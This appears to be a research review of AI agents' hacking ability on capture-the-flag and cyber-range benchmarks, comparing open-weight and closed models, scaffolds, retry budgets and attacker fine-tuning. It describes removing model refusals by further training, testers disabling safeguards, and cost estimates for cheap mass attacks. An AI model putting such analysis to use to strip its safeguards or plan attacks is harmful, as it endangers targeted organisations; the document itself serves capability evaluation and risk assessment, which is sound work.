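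The 40% and 95% results are not directly comparable. Palisade dropped 15 tasks, most of which needed internet resources that were no longer available. It also used newer models, with o1-preview writing the plan and GPT-4o choosing the actions. It allowed 30 turns and up to five attempts per task.

Palisade also compared results for the same model under different conditions. On the 85 remaining tasks, GPT-4 solved 40 with one attempt and 53 with ten. GPT-4o, in the same basic scaffold, went from 26 to 43, or about half the tasks. When GPT-4o both planned and acted in the improved scaffold, it solved 79, or over 90%, with only five attempts.

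Palisade also changed one part of its best agent at a time, starting from 81 solved tasks:

| Change | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| Smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, chooses the actions | 71 |
| Older way of reading the model's commands | 73 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No extra software installed | 78 |
| No planning step | 78 |

The command format mattered more than planning or extra tools. If a scaffold often parses a model's commands incorrectly, a low score may mostly reflect those errors rather than the model's hacking ability.

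Some of the improvement may come from memorization. Palisade's agents occasionally submitted hidden strings that belonged to other tasks, which suggests the models had seen parts of the benchmark in training. When Palisade asked an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those looked easy. The researchers could not rule out contamination but still believed the gains from better scaffolding were real.

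### Willingness and ability

A model's refusal to answer can look like ignorance in a test score. Wallace and colleagues found that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored 0 on a set of long-answer biology questions because it declined to answer them. After further training that removed its refusals and also taught it more biology, it scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%.

The same study found nothing comparable in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests, so training it not to refuse didn't help, and even additional training on hacking tasks made little difference. Most of its failures were general problems, such as misjudging how long commands would take, struggling with tool formats and giving up on promising approaches too early.

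Other researchers have also found few refusals in hacking tests. *PentestEval* (2025) recorded six in 648 attempts to write or revise an exploit, two of them from gpt-oss. It reran those six and left the refusals out of its capability scores, a sensible way to separate willingness from ability. In 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its planned open-weight release. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. For the American closed models in the comparison, the testers switched off the safeguards around the models to measure their full ability.

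When refusals do occur, they can depend on the prompt as well as the model. *BountyBench* (2025) found them in one agent, built on OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, and only rarely in the others, and suggests that the wording of the instructions may explain the difference. Jones and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused either every task or none, depending on how they presented the target. A refusal rate measured with one set of prompts may therefore not apply to another.

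Jones and colleagues also show how a combined score can hide why a model fails. They calculate a model's "utility" by multiplying the share of tasks it can solve by the share it doesn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 13% and NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron Super 120B scored 2%, so both look nearly useless. But Opus refused 85% of the time, which implies that it could solve about 87% of the tasks. Nemotron refused only 3%, so it could solve hardly any. The researchers attribute Nemotron's failures to malformed tool calls and a tendency to stop early, rather than a lack of security knowledge. Removing refusals would therefore release a great deal of ability in a model like Opus but almost none in Nemotron, though a scaffold that fixed Nemotron's tool calls might release more.

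Refusals explain little of the open-weight models' poor performance in these hacking tests, so an "uncensored" label on a copy of one of these models is weak evidence that it hacks better than the original.

### When a chat-based test overstates ability

A good score in a chat-based test can also be misleading. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that models answered single-choice questions about CTF techniques well, but did significantly worse when they had to produce the answers themselves. They often knew a technique but didn't recognise when to use it. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) similarly found that models did well on knowledge questions and basic challenges, but had significant limitations in realistic attacks with several steps.

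Models may also have memorised the answers. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) asked models for the answers to BOTS v1, an old public security exercise, without giving them any tools. Some models answered a substantial share correctly, although they had no way to investigate. A chat-based test built from public material could reward such recall.

Koyalwar's study suggests why a model that knows how an attack works can still fail to carry it out. Koyalwar, who works for the security company ProjectDiscovery, ran open and closed models against 54 practice websites without telling them anything about the sites' flaws. He then read the logs of 54 failed runs by hand. The agent had failed to find the flaw in only one of them. In 46, it had attacked the right flaw but could not complete the attack. Two of the agents would probably have gotten full marks on a quiz. One worked out the entire attack correctly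 but failed because of a single wrongly formatted character. The other named the right technique three times in 40 turns but did something else each time.

Koyalwar classified the logs himself. The practice sites were also small, so a large company's network might well produce more failures of discovery. He can't yet say how many of the 46 runs failed because the model was incapable of finishing and how many would have succeeded with more turns, another attempt or a better scaffold. His two methods of separating these cases give estimates that differ by a factor of about five.

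## How much can an attacker gain from a small budget for improving the agent?

An attacker whose agent fails can run it again, give it more time, or change the model or the scaffold. Two 2025 studies measured how much such changes help, and their results look almost contradictory. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, raised an open-weight agent's success rate by more than 40% with less than $36 of computing. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI simulated an attacker who could spend seven figures and found almost no improvement.

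Open-weight models have improved so much since then that neither study is a good guide to what an agent can do today. The comparison is still useful because much of the difference comes from the studies' different baselines.

### What the attacker could change

Wei and colleagues put Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in an existing scaffold for CTF tasks. They removed the tool that let the agent give up. The attacker's budget was eight GPU-hours, the equivalent of running one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip, for eight hours. With that budget, the attacker could vary five things:

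| What changes | When the attacker pays for it | Does the target have to reset? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts (k) | During the attack | Yes |
| Rounds allowed in each attempt (N) | During the attack | No |
| Task instructions, which the model revises after each failure | During the attack | Yes |
| The model itself, trained further on its own successful runs | Before the attack | No |
| The scaffold's workflow, which the model redesigns | Before the attack | No |

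An attacker can reuse a better model or workflow on later targets, whereas money spent during an attack helps only against that target. But improving the agent beforehand requires something to practise on, and Wei and colleagues suggest that an attacker could gather information about a target and build an imitation of it.

The study did not let the attacker use a stronger model or outside knowledge. If a stronger model had supplied solutions, it would be hard to tell how much of the danger came from the open-weight model, which matters for legal responsibility. The study cites SB-1047, a vetoed California bill that would have covered modified copies of a model up to a set amount of extra computing. Real attackers can use stronger models and outside knowledge, so the study may understate what they could achieve.

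The team used three benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from four hacking competitions, and NYU CTF has 200 from a competition run by New York University. The third, InterCode-CTF, is the set of high-school tasks on which Palisade's agents had already scored 95%. After dropping ten broken InterCode tasks, the team used 54 for practice and 36 for the test that produced the 40% figure.

### How pass@k works

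Retrying raises a score even when nothing about the agent improves. To measure this, researchers run the agent n times on a task and count the c runs that succeed. They then calculate how often a random group of k runs would include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures. In the earlier example, the agent succeeds in 3 of 12 runs. There are 792 ways to choose five of the 12 runs, and 126 of those groups come entirely from the nine failures. The pass@5 score is therefore 1 − 126/792, or 0.84, compared with 0.25 for a single attempt.

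At k = 10 the same agent scores 1, because any ten of the 12 runs must include a success. That score overstates the certainty of success on an individual task. If each attempt really has a 25% chance of success and the attempts are independent, all ten will fail about 6% of the time.

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks, so it doesn't show how the successes are spread. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 0.5 however often it tries, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0.5 with one attempt and 0.97 with five. Most agents fall between these two, so the first few retries help a lot and later ones less.

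### Where the 40% comes from

With one attempt of up to 20 rounds, the Princeton agent scored 0.58 on the InterCode test tasks, solving about 21 of the 36. A 40% increase raised the score by 0.23 to about 0.81, or at least 29 tasks.

The baseline allows one attempt, while the improved score allows many. Wei and colleagues also counted the tasks that remained unsolved after each additional attempt, which makes it possible to see how much retrying contributed:

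| Attempts | Unsolved with plain retries (of 36) | Unsolved with revised instructions (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 8.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

Ten plain attempts raise the average number of solved tasks from 20.9 to 29.0, a gain of 39% with the same model, scaffold and instructions. Retrying alone therefore accounts for nearly all of the headline figure. The second attempt adds 3.6 solved tasks, while the tenth adds only 0.3.

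The budget covered 33 plain attempts at the whole test set, or 15 with revised instructions. It covered only five if each attempt could last 50 rounds instead of 20. Attempts at all 36 tasks cost $36, or about a dollar per task.

The study ranks revised instructions as the most dangerous of the five changes. After a failed run, the model writes short advice for its next attempt, which takes only one extra call. But in these counts, the lead of revised instructions over plain retries was always less than one task. The two columns also differ by 1.1 tasks on the first attempt, before any revision, so chance alone can produce a gap of that size.

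In one example from the paper, the agent failed to decode a short message, then wrote itself advice that was mostly about guessing better keys. On the next run it solved the task by shifting each letter along the alphabet, which the advice hadn't mentioned, so a plain retry might have done as well.

Comparing one attempt with many is fair only when the target can be reset, because a stateful target keeps the effects of the first failure. If the target can be reset, a single-attempt score would badly understate the attacker's chances.

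### Targets that cannot be reset

For stateful targets, Wei and colleagues counted only the first attempt. That leaves the attacker with more rounds, further training and a new workflow.

Raising the limit from 20 to 30 rounds reduced the unsolved InterCode tasks slightly, from 16.2 to 15.1, and the improvement stopped at 40 rounds. On the harder benchmarks, tripling the limit from 10 to 30 made almost no difference to the results of a single attempt. Unsolved NYU tasks fell from 194.9 to 193.2 of 200, and unsolved Cybench tasks fell from 38.0 to 37.5 of 40.

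The extra rounds mostly changed how the agent failed. On the NYU tasks, it ran out of rounds much less often, but the number of tasks it failed because of badly formatted output rose from 14 to 61. It also filled its context window on 32 tasks, up from 13. In one run with a limit of 60 rounds, the agent began repeating itself in the fifth round and continued until the end.

Further training took 7.1 GPU-hours, or about $32, and used only 33 successful runs from the practice tasks. Wei and colleagues report that after five passes over this material the model did consistently better on new tasks, but it left 16.8 tasks unsolved per attempt, compared with 16.2 for the original model. After ten passes the figure was 16.6, and the agent got stuck on a single approach twice as often. Training of this kind makes a model's attempts more alike, which reduces the value of retrying.

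Redesigning the workflow worked best. After two iterations, the agent left 13.2 tasks unsolved on its first attempt and solved about 15% more than before. Seven more iterations brought no further gain. The new workflow eliminated formatting failures, which had left 2.9 tasks unsolved, but the agent ran out of rounds more often.

So the attacker's $36 buys a gain of roughly 15% against a stateful target, compared with 40% against one that resets. Even 15% may be too high, because the test tasks were not stateful and counting only first attempts doesn't reproduce a defender who notices the attack and reacts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) proposes practice networks where AI defenders monitor the system and respond during the attack. It cites the gain of over 40% as evidence that fixed tests understate the danger. But an attacker on such a network would lose most of that gain, because each failure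 could change the target before the next attempt.

Attackers who don't care whom they hit are less constrained. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of breaking into a company, and any failure alerts the defenders. It would be a poor tool against one chosen victim, but trying once at each of 200 similar companies would produce ten break-ins on average.

*Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model of that name, describes an outside test by Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland. The testers found the model of limited use for attacks, well below other common open-weight models, and too poor at following structured formats for automated attacks. The model's safety team saw no reason to block the release. The model's low general ability is more reassuring than its formatting problems, since a new workflow removed formatting failures from the Princeton agent for about $25 of computing. Whether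 the same would work for Apertus is unknown.

### OpenAI's larger budget

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues studied the worst that someone could do with it. They simulated an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a large budget, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

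The team trained the model on 264 CTF challenges using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for runs that succeed. The set included challenges from high-school and university competitions and some of unknown difficulty. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. It also gave the agent a web browser and blocked sites that contained solutions.

Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss scored higher than o3, the closed OpenAI model used for comparison. The trained agent didn't try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

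The researchers then trained the model on successful runs by a stronger internal model. They also had it propose several next steps at each point and choose the best. Neither these methods nor the others they tried added more than four percentage points.

The results on cyber ranges were worse. OpenAI used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. The medium one imitated an online shop in which the agent had to move between several machines and exploit a series of weaknesses. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0% on all five. OpenAI expected a security professional to solve them all.

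Besides the general problems with timing, tools and persistence described earlier, the agent sometimes gave up and guessed the answer, or used the hints poorly. More hacking practice did not correct these problems. This did not surprise Wallace and colleagues, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to act as an agent.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

Wallace and colleagues also asked whether an attacker could make up for a weak model by trying repeatedly. They fitted this curve to their scores on the professional challenges:

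pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and α reflects how much attempts resemble each other. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. A lower value means later attempts tend to repeat earlier failures, so each adds less. From this curve, the researchers estimated that the agent would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%.

Small differences in α can change this estimate greatly. A hypothetical agent with a 10% chance per attempt would reach 75% after about 13 attempts if α were 1, but would need about 173 if α were 0.5. The curve also uses one value of p for all the challenges, although some are much harder than others. A caption elsewhere in the paper links "hundreds" of attempts to a target of 50%, not 75%. The figure of 367 is best read as several hundred attempts, assuming the curve holds.

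Several hundred attempts could still be affordable against a target that resets. The Princeton agent made 33 attempts at each of 36 easy tasks for a total of $36, or about three cents an attempt. At that rate, 367 attempts would cost roughly $11. gpt-oss would cost more on professional challenges, because it is a larger model and would probably work longer on each one. But even at a hundred times the price, or about $1,100, money alone would not stop a well-funded group.

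### Why the two studies disagree

| | Wei and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Attacker's budget | Under $36 | Seven figures, in dollars |
| Main test | 36 high-school tasks | Professional tasks and five cyber ranges |
| Attempts in the baseline | 1 | Apparently 12 |
| Outside help | None | Training data from a stronger model, in one experiment |
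| Main result | Over 40% more tasks solved | No clear improvement |

The number of attempts in the baseline probably matters most. OpenAI calculated its margins of error for pass@12, which indicates that the scores before training already allowed 12 attempts and so included most of the benefit of retrying. If Wei and colleagues had used their own ten-attempt score as the baseline, revising the instructions ten times would have raised it by about 1%.

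The gain also depends on task difficulty, and is largest on tasks that the agent already solves some of the time. Many high-school tasks were in this category for Qwen, but none of OpenAI's cyber ranges were for gpt-oss. In a single attempt of 20 rounds, the Princeton agent solved an average of between six and seven of the 200 NYU tasks, and between two and three of the 40 Cybench tasks. More attempts improved its scores on both benchmarks, but from a very low level.

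The two models also differed in their initial abilities. The Qwen model often produced output that the scaffold couldn't parse, which is easy to fix. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to use tools and complete long tasks, so an attacker had fewer easy improvements left to make.

The studies overlap less than their results suggest. OpenAI concentrated on training and did not have the model redesign its workflow, the change that helped the Princeton agent most on a single attempt. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple, with only a terminal or a browser, and cite earlier work in which scaffolds did better by tracking state and handing parts of the job to other agents. Some of gpt-oss's problems, such as wasting time on slow commands, look like ones a better scaffold could reduce.

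They also note that their training set was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they didn't try combining gpt-oss with other models. OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, since the results contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The study is good evidence that a modest amount of extra hacking practice did little for this model, but weaker evidence that a determined attacker could not have improved the agent in some other way.

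### Larger budgets and newer models

In 2025, extra rounds soon stopped helping the Princeton agent because it repeated itself. Newer models make better use of long runs. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI produced with the security company Irregular, found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. AISI reports that no model finished its simulated corporate network on a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

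These findings cover leading models in general, so they don't show how long an open-weight model would keep improving. But they change what counts as a small budget, because a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4-Pro costs $1.19, and $36 would pay for 30 runs. An attacker with the Princeton study's budget could give the agent far more time on a single target.

Spending more appears to help attackers more than investigators. *Beyond Success Rate* found that agents solved steadily more Cybench tasks as the budget for each task increased. On a defensive exercise that involved searching security records, the strongest models came close to their best scores within about 20 tool calls, and raising the spending limit for the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash produced little gain. The study compared only one defensive exercise with one set of CTF tasks, so the pattern may not hold for security work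 in general.

OpenAI's scores of 0% on cyber ranges also no longer reflect what open-weight models can do. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in a British and American government test in 2026, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11. Those agents worked on a different network and received credit for partial progress, so their results can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

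A stronger starting model could make small improvements either more valuable or less valuable. An agent that already gets halfway through an attack may need to complete only a few more steps reliably to finish, and one extra retry at the right point could be enough. But newer models may have fewer of the simple faults that made the Qwen agent easy to improve.

More recent work casts some doubt on OpenAI's finding that training adds little. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) report that a seven-person team trained three open-weight Qwen models further and raised their success rates by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym, a benchmark of software vulnerabilities, and 10.49% on CTF tasks. These results are self-reported, and the team used 164,269 recorded runs, compared with 33 in the Princeton study. It also used stronger closed models as teachers, so its gains are weak evidence of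 what an attacker could achieve with $36 and an open-weight model alone.

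## Do specialised hacking frameworks outperform a plain coding agent?

Some specialised hacking frameworks outperform a plain coding agent by a modest margin, but many do worse. A specialised framework is a scaffold with components built for attacking systems, such as a planner that follows the stages of a penetration test, a library of known flaws, or a separate agent that checks exploits. A plain agent has only the general tools needed to read files, write code, run commands and react to the output. A fair comparison runs both on the same model, but few published scores come from such comparisons.

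### Why published scores seldom settle the question

Developers tend to test a new framework on a recent model and compare the result with older frameworks' published scores on older models. The scores reported for MAPTA, AWE and Red-MIRROR can't show which design is better. MAPTA, which divides the work between a coordinator, agents that attack from a sandbox and an agent that validates exploits, ran on GPT-5. AWE, which has separate procedures for different kinds of web flaw, ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Red-MIRROR, which adds shared memory and a library of techniques, reported its score on 50 selected tasks from a set of 104.

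Changing only the model can greatly change an agent's score. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) tested OpenAI's coding agent Codex on the same 104 tasks with three models. Codex solved an average of 67.3% with GPT-5, 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The last score is slightly above the 91% that PentestGPT v2 reached with Claude Opus 4.5, although Codex has no security-specific components. A framework tested with GPT-5.5 could therefore score 25 points higher than Codex with GPT-5 even if the framework itself added nothing.

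The newer models' larger budgets explain little of the gain. GPT-5.5 could spend up to $5 per task, compared with $0.75 for GPT-5, but it solved 89 of the 104 tasks for $0.75 or less each.

### The XBOW benchmark

These 104 tasks are the XBOW benchmark, on which Deng and colleagues also tested PentestGPT v2. Each is a capture-the-flag task built around a vulnerable web application, and together they cover 26 types of flaw. XBOW, the company behind the benchmark, has a business interest in the field because it runs autonomous penetration tests on live systems every day, according to Ziegler (2026) in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks. Here's What the Industry Gets Wrong*.

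Peng and colleagues explain that XBOW paid penetration-testing firms to write original tasks and kept them confidential until release so that models could not have memorised them. XBOW also embedded canary strings, unique markers that help reveal whether the tasks have since entered a model's training data. The tasks are now public, so newer models may have seen them. Dhakal and colleagues put a new random string in each task before every run so that a model can't recite a memorised answer, though it could still remember how the application works.

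The benchmark measures whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in a single web application. It has no active defenders or multi-machine networks.

### Three plain agents on one model

Dhakal and colleagues at the company Kroda Labs first compared three plain agents: Codex, OpenCode and Pi. All three used GPT-5, had the same tools and could spend up to $0.75 on each task. Each agent attempted the full benchmark twice.

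| Agent | Solved, run 1 | Solved, run 2 | Solved in either run | Solved in both | Cost per run | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 70 | 70 | 81 | 59 | $27.71 | $0.40 |
| OpenCode | 57 | 54 | 67 | 44 | $11.93 | $0.21 |
| Pi | 58 | 46 | 65 | 39 | $12.00 | $0.23 |

The last column shows the cost of a run divided by the average number of tasks solved, so it includes money spent on failed tasks. Codex solved the most tasks, but each success cost nearly twice as much as with the other agents. OpenCode and Pi were cheaper partly because they gave up sooner, which also left them fewer chances to recover from a bad start.

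Two runs of OpenCode cost $23.86 and solved 67 tasks between them, while one run of Codex cost $27.71 and solved 70. If the target can be reset, an attacker could therefore make up most of the difference by running OpenCode twice. OpenAI designed Codex for its own models, so Codex's lead may not carry over to an open-weight model.

Adding security instructions that told Codex to act like a penetration tester didn't help. It solved 64 and 58 tasks in two runs with a detailed set of instructions, and 60 and 68 with a broader set. Both versions cost at least 16% more than unmodified Codex. Some of the decline may be chance, because 22 tasks changed between solved and unsolved across two runs of unmodified Codex.

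### Plain agents against MAPTA and PentestGPT v2

The study then compared Codex's scores with the published scores of two specialised frameworks, using the closest matching models. MAPTA solved 76.9% of the tasks with GPT-5, 9.6 points more than Codex's average. PentestGPT v2 solved 85% with GPT-5.2, 5.2 points more than Codex.

MAPTA was also cheaper. It solved 80 tasks for $21.38, or about $0.27 each, compared with $0.40 for Codex. The costs of PentestGPT v2 are harder to compare because its reported $0.18 per task is a median, while Codex's $0.49 is an average. A few very expensive failures can raise an average while barely changing a median, and Codex's failures with GPT-5.2 cost $1.43 each on average, compared with $0.25 for its successes.

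Repeated runs closed the gap in tasks solved. Two runs of Codex with GPT-5 solved 81 tasks between them, one more than MAPTA. With GPT-5.2, two runs solved 88.5%, 3.5 points more than PentestGPT v2. But this compares two Codex attempts with one published score for each framework, and the frameworks would probably also improve with a second attempt. The two GPT-5 runs cost $55.42, about 2.6 times as much as MAPTA.

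Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun either framework, so differences in budget or setup could explain part of the gaps. They also repaired about 40 of the applications, so Codex and MAPTA may not have faced identical tasks.

Even so, most of the gain in the PentestGPT v2 experiment described earlier disappears when the baseline is a good coding agent. The added components raised GPT-5.2's score from 54% to 85%, but Codex solved about 80% with the same model. With GPT-5, Codex also did far better than the five older security agents in that study, none of which scored above 49%.

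### Thirteen frameworks on an open-weight model

Peng and colleagues provide the most relevant comparison for open-weight agents. They ran 13 specialised frameworks and two plain coding agents on tasks from the XBOW benchmark, all with the open-weight model DeepSeek v3.2. Each agent attempted the tasks twice. Because they ran every agent themselves, their comparison doesn't depend on other teams' published scores.

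The plain agents, Kimi CLI and Claude Code, scored 72 and 69 with only brief instructions, better than most of the specialised frameworks. One framework, Cruiser, scored 42, and removing its library of hacking knowledge raised that to 57.

The best framework, LuaN1aoAgent, scored 83, or 90 without its own library. It beat Kimi CLI by 11 to 18 points, a larger lead than MAPTA or PentestGPT v2 had over Codex. The highest of 13 scores is likely to include some luck, but this is still good evidence that a well-designed framework can improve an open-weight model's performance. But an attacker who picks a framework without testing it could easily choose one that performs worse than a free coding agent.

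Tasks with several linked flaws remained difficult. In the chained-attack cases that Peng and colleagues examined, 83% of attempts stalled before completing the chain.

### Better architecture or more attempts?

A framework with several agents often makes several attempts at the same problem. If it beats a single agent, the reason may be how the agents work together or simply the number of attempts.

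David and Gervais (2026), who had earlier created MAPTA, tested this directly in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*. They built 20 small vulnerable programs, half of them web services, and tried five arrangements of agents with the same instructions and tools. They ran every combination using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight Kimi K2, with and without access to the source code, for a total of 600 runs, or 120 per arrangement. A finding counted as confirmed only if the agent named the correct type of flaw and demonstrated it.

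| Arrangement | Runs with a confirmed finding | Cost per confirmed finding |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three independent agents, best result kept | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Three agents that vote on what to try | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| A central planner that directs specialists | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| Two branches, one led by a planner | 51.7% | $0.155 |

The most successful arrangement ran three copies of the single agent independently and kept the best result, much like an attacker trying three times. This cost about three times as much as running one agent. The extra copies raised the success rate by 20 percentage points when the agents couldn't see the source code, and by about 7 when they could.

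The central planner did poorly partly because of how David and Gervais built it. The planner listed several possible flaws, but the system tested only the first. A planner that tried the next one after a failure might do much better.

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found more benefit from planning. The study tested three designs with GPT-5 on 30 XBOW tasks, giving each design three attempts per task. The first was a single agent. The second added an evaluator that could reject a proposed action before it ran, and the third also had a planner that explored the application and chose a strategy.

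All three designs solved 19 tasks at least once, but the single agent succeeded in 45 of its 90 runs, compared with 50 for the design with an evaluator and 53 for the full design. The planner and evaluator made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, but did not increase the number of tasks it could solve. They also reduced the average cost of a run from $0.90 to $0.59, and the cost per successful run from $1.80 to about $1.00. However, the average run time rose from 337 to 926 seconds because the extra agents needed time to plan and check.

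The planner identified the right flaw in 23 tasks, and the other agents exploited it in 19 of them. Recognising the flaw was therefore the main obstacle, whereas Koyalwar found that agents usually attacked the right flaw but failed to finish. Bouchari and colleagues report that their agents had no browser and so failed every cross-site scripting task, in which an attacker makes a website run hostile code in a visitor's browser. Yet Codex with GPT-5, also without a dedicated browser tool, solved 72% of such tasks in Dhakal and colleagues' larger set.

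Claude Code also solved 19 of the 30 tasks, in only one run. It used Claude Opus 4.5, so this result is weak evidence about whether its scaffold was better.

#### The shared-blackboard experiment

Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* that combining different scaffolds works best. They tested five scaffolds on 33 tasks from Cybench, the collection of competition tasks that the Princeton team also used. Seven of the eight researchers work at Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company that makes the model used in the experiment (alias2-mini) and two of the five scaffolds (CAI and GCAI). The company has a commercial interest in the model and the combined system.

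| Scaffold | Type | Solved (of 33) | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 15 | $5,122 | $341 |
| Codex | Coding agent | 15 | $1,713 | $114 |
| Mistral Vibe | Coding agent | 10 | $970 | $97 |
| GCAI | Security framework | 10 | $1,279 | $128 |
| CAI | Security framework | 7 | $727 | $104 |
| Four scaffolds in parallel, no sharing | Combination | 17 | $7,322 | $431 |
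| Four scaffolds with a shared blackboard | Combination | 19 | $5,480 | $288 |

The two best individual scaffolds were general coding agents. The company's own security frameworks solved fewer tasks, a result that is more credible because it goes against the company's interest. CAI's low score partly reflects a smaller budget, since it was limited to $10 and 100 turns per task.

The combined system ran every scaffold except Mistral Vibe at the same time and let them exchange findings through a shared file called a blackboard. It solved 19 tasks, two more than the same four scaffolds solved without sharing.

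Communication probably explains less of this gain than the headline suggests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list five tasks that the shared system gained over the parallel one and one that it lost, a net gain of four, but their totals show a gain of only two. CAI, which never read or wrote to the blackboard, solved three of the five listed tasks. The other agents' notes could not have helped it, so a lucky second attempt is the more likely explanation for those three.

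More attempts with one scaffold might have done as well as the shared system. Three runs of Codex would cost about $5,139, slightly less than that system, but the researchers ran each scaffold only once per task. In a separate test with three attempts per task, alias2-mini solved 16 of the 33 tasks, one fewer than the four scaffolds solved without sharing, although that test had different time and spending limits.

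The paper's figures conflict elsewhere too. An appendix gives Claude Code's total cost as $1,431 instead of $5,122, and lists 19 tasks solved by CAI alone instead of seven. The main cost figures match a flat price of $5 per million tokens, so the ratios between scaffolds are more informative than the dollar amounts.

The same problem affects comparisons outside security. *ReCreate* (2026) reports that five coding scaffolds on GPT-4o solved 184 of 300 software problems between them, while the best one solved 147. It concludes that different scaffolds let the same model solve different problems. That may be true, but the combined score also reflects five attempts at each problem, so a fair test would compare it with the combined score from five runs of the best scaffold.

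Together, the security studies suggest that a good coding agent provides most of what a specialised framework offers, and that extra attempts often add as much as extra components. Architecture matters more when an attacker has only one chance, as on a stateful target. The extra reliability that Bouchari and colleagues measured would be most valuable there, although all of these studies reset their targets between runs.

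### What each success costs

A scaffold can also change the cost of an attack without changing the success rate much. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, submitted to a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Vats and Golev (2026) tested three general-purpose scaffolds with the open-weight MiniMax M2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. They used 50 command-line tasks, most of them unrelated to security.

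For each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points across scaffolds, and most of those differences could be chance. Tokens used per solved task differed about 40-fold. With Qwen, the Goose scaffold used 28,142 tokens per solved task and OpenCode used 1,147,740.

The 40-fold figure is probably too high. Goose's total works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, against about 26,000 for OpenCode. A scaffold normally sends the model its instructions and history on every turn, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded between 1,600 and 37,800 tokens in the first request alone. Goose's count may therefore omit some tokens. Vats and Golev accept that counting differences may have contributed to the gap. OpenCode and the third scaffold, OpenHands, counted tokens the same way, and their totals differed by less than a factor of two.

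*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a larger study, also found a smaller difference between scaffolds. It tested three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks, with each model in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three.

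In other programming tests, the scaffold had a larger effect on success. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), where agents program video games, every model tested with several scaffolds did best in Claude Code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, although the range was much narrower for newer Claude models. The survey also found that more complex scaffolds did not reliably do better.

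At the prices in Dhakal and colleagues' study, an attacker with $100 could solve about 250 tasks with Codex or about 465 with OpenCode, assuming an unlimited supply of similar targets. OpenCode fails more often, but it would suit an attacker who wanted to break into as many websites as possible. Codex would be the better choice for a single attempt on a particular website.

With GPT-5, Codex spent about 62% of its budget on tasks it failed to solve, averaging $0.51 on each, compared with $0.15 on each task it solved. A scaffold that stops hopeless attempts sooner can save a lot of money even if it doesn't solve any more tasks.

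An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private hardware pays no fee per token, but each token still takes computing time. If one scaffold needs twice as many tokens as another, the same machine can attack only about half as many targets in a day.

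## How far do the best open-weight agents trail the closed frontier?

Recent estimates put the best open-weight model about four to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking ability. But the leading closed models still succeed far more often on long attacks. A lag of a few months can leave a gap this large because closed models have improved very quickly since April 2026.

The best evidence comes from organisations that run open and closed models in the same set-up, mainly AISI, CAISI and Irregular.

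### GLM-5.3 and Irregular's attack scenarios

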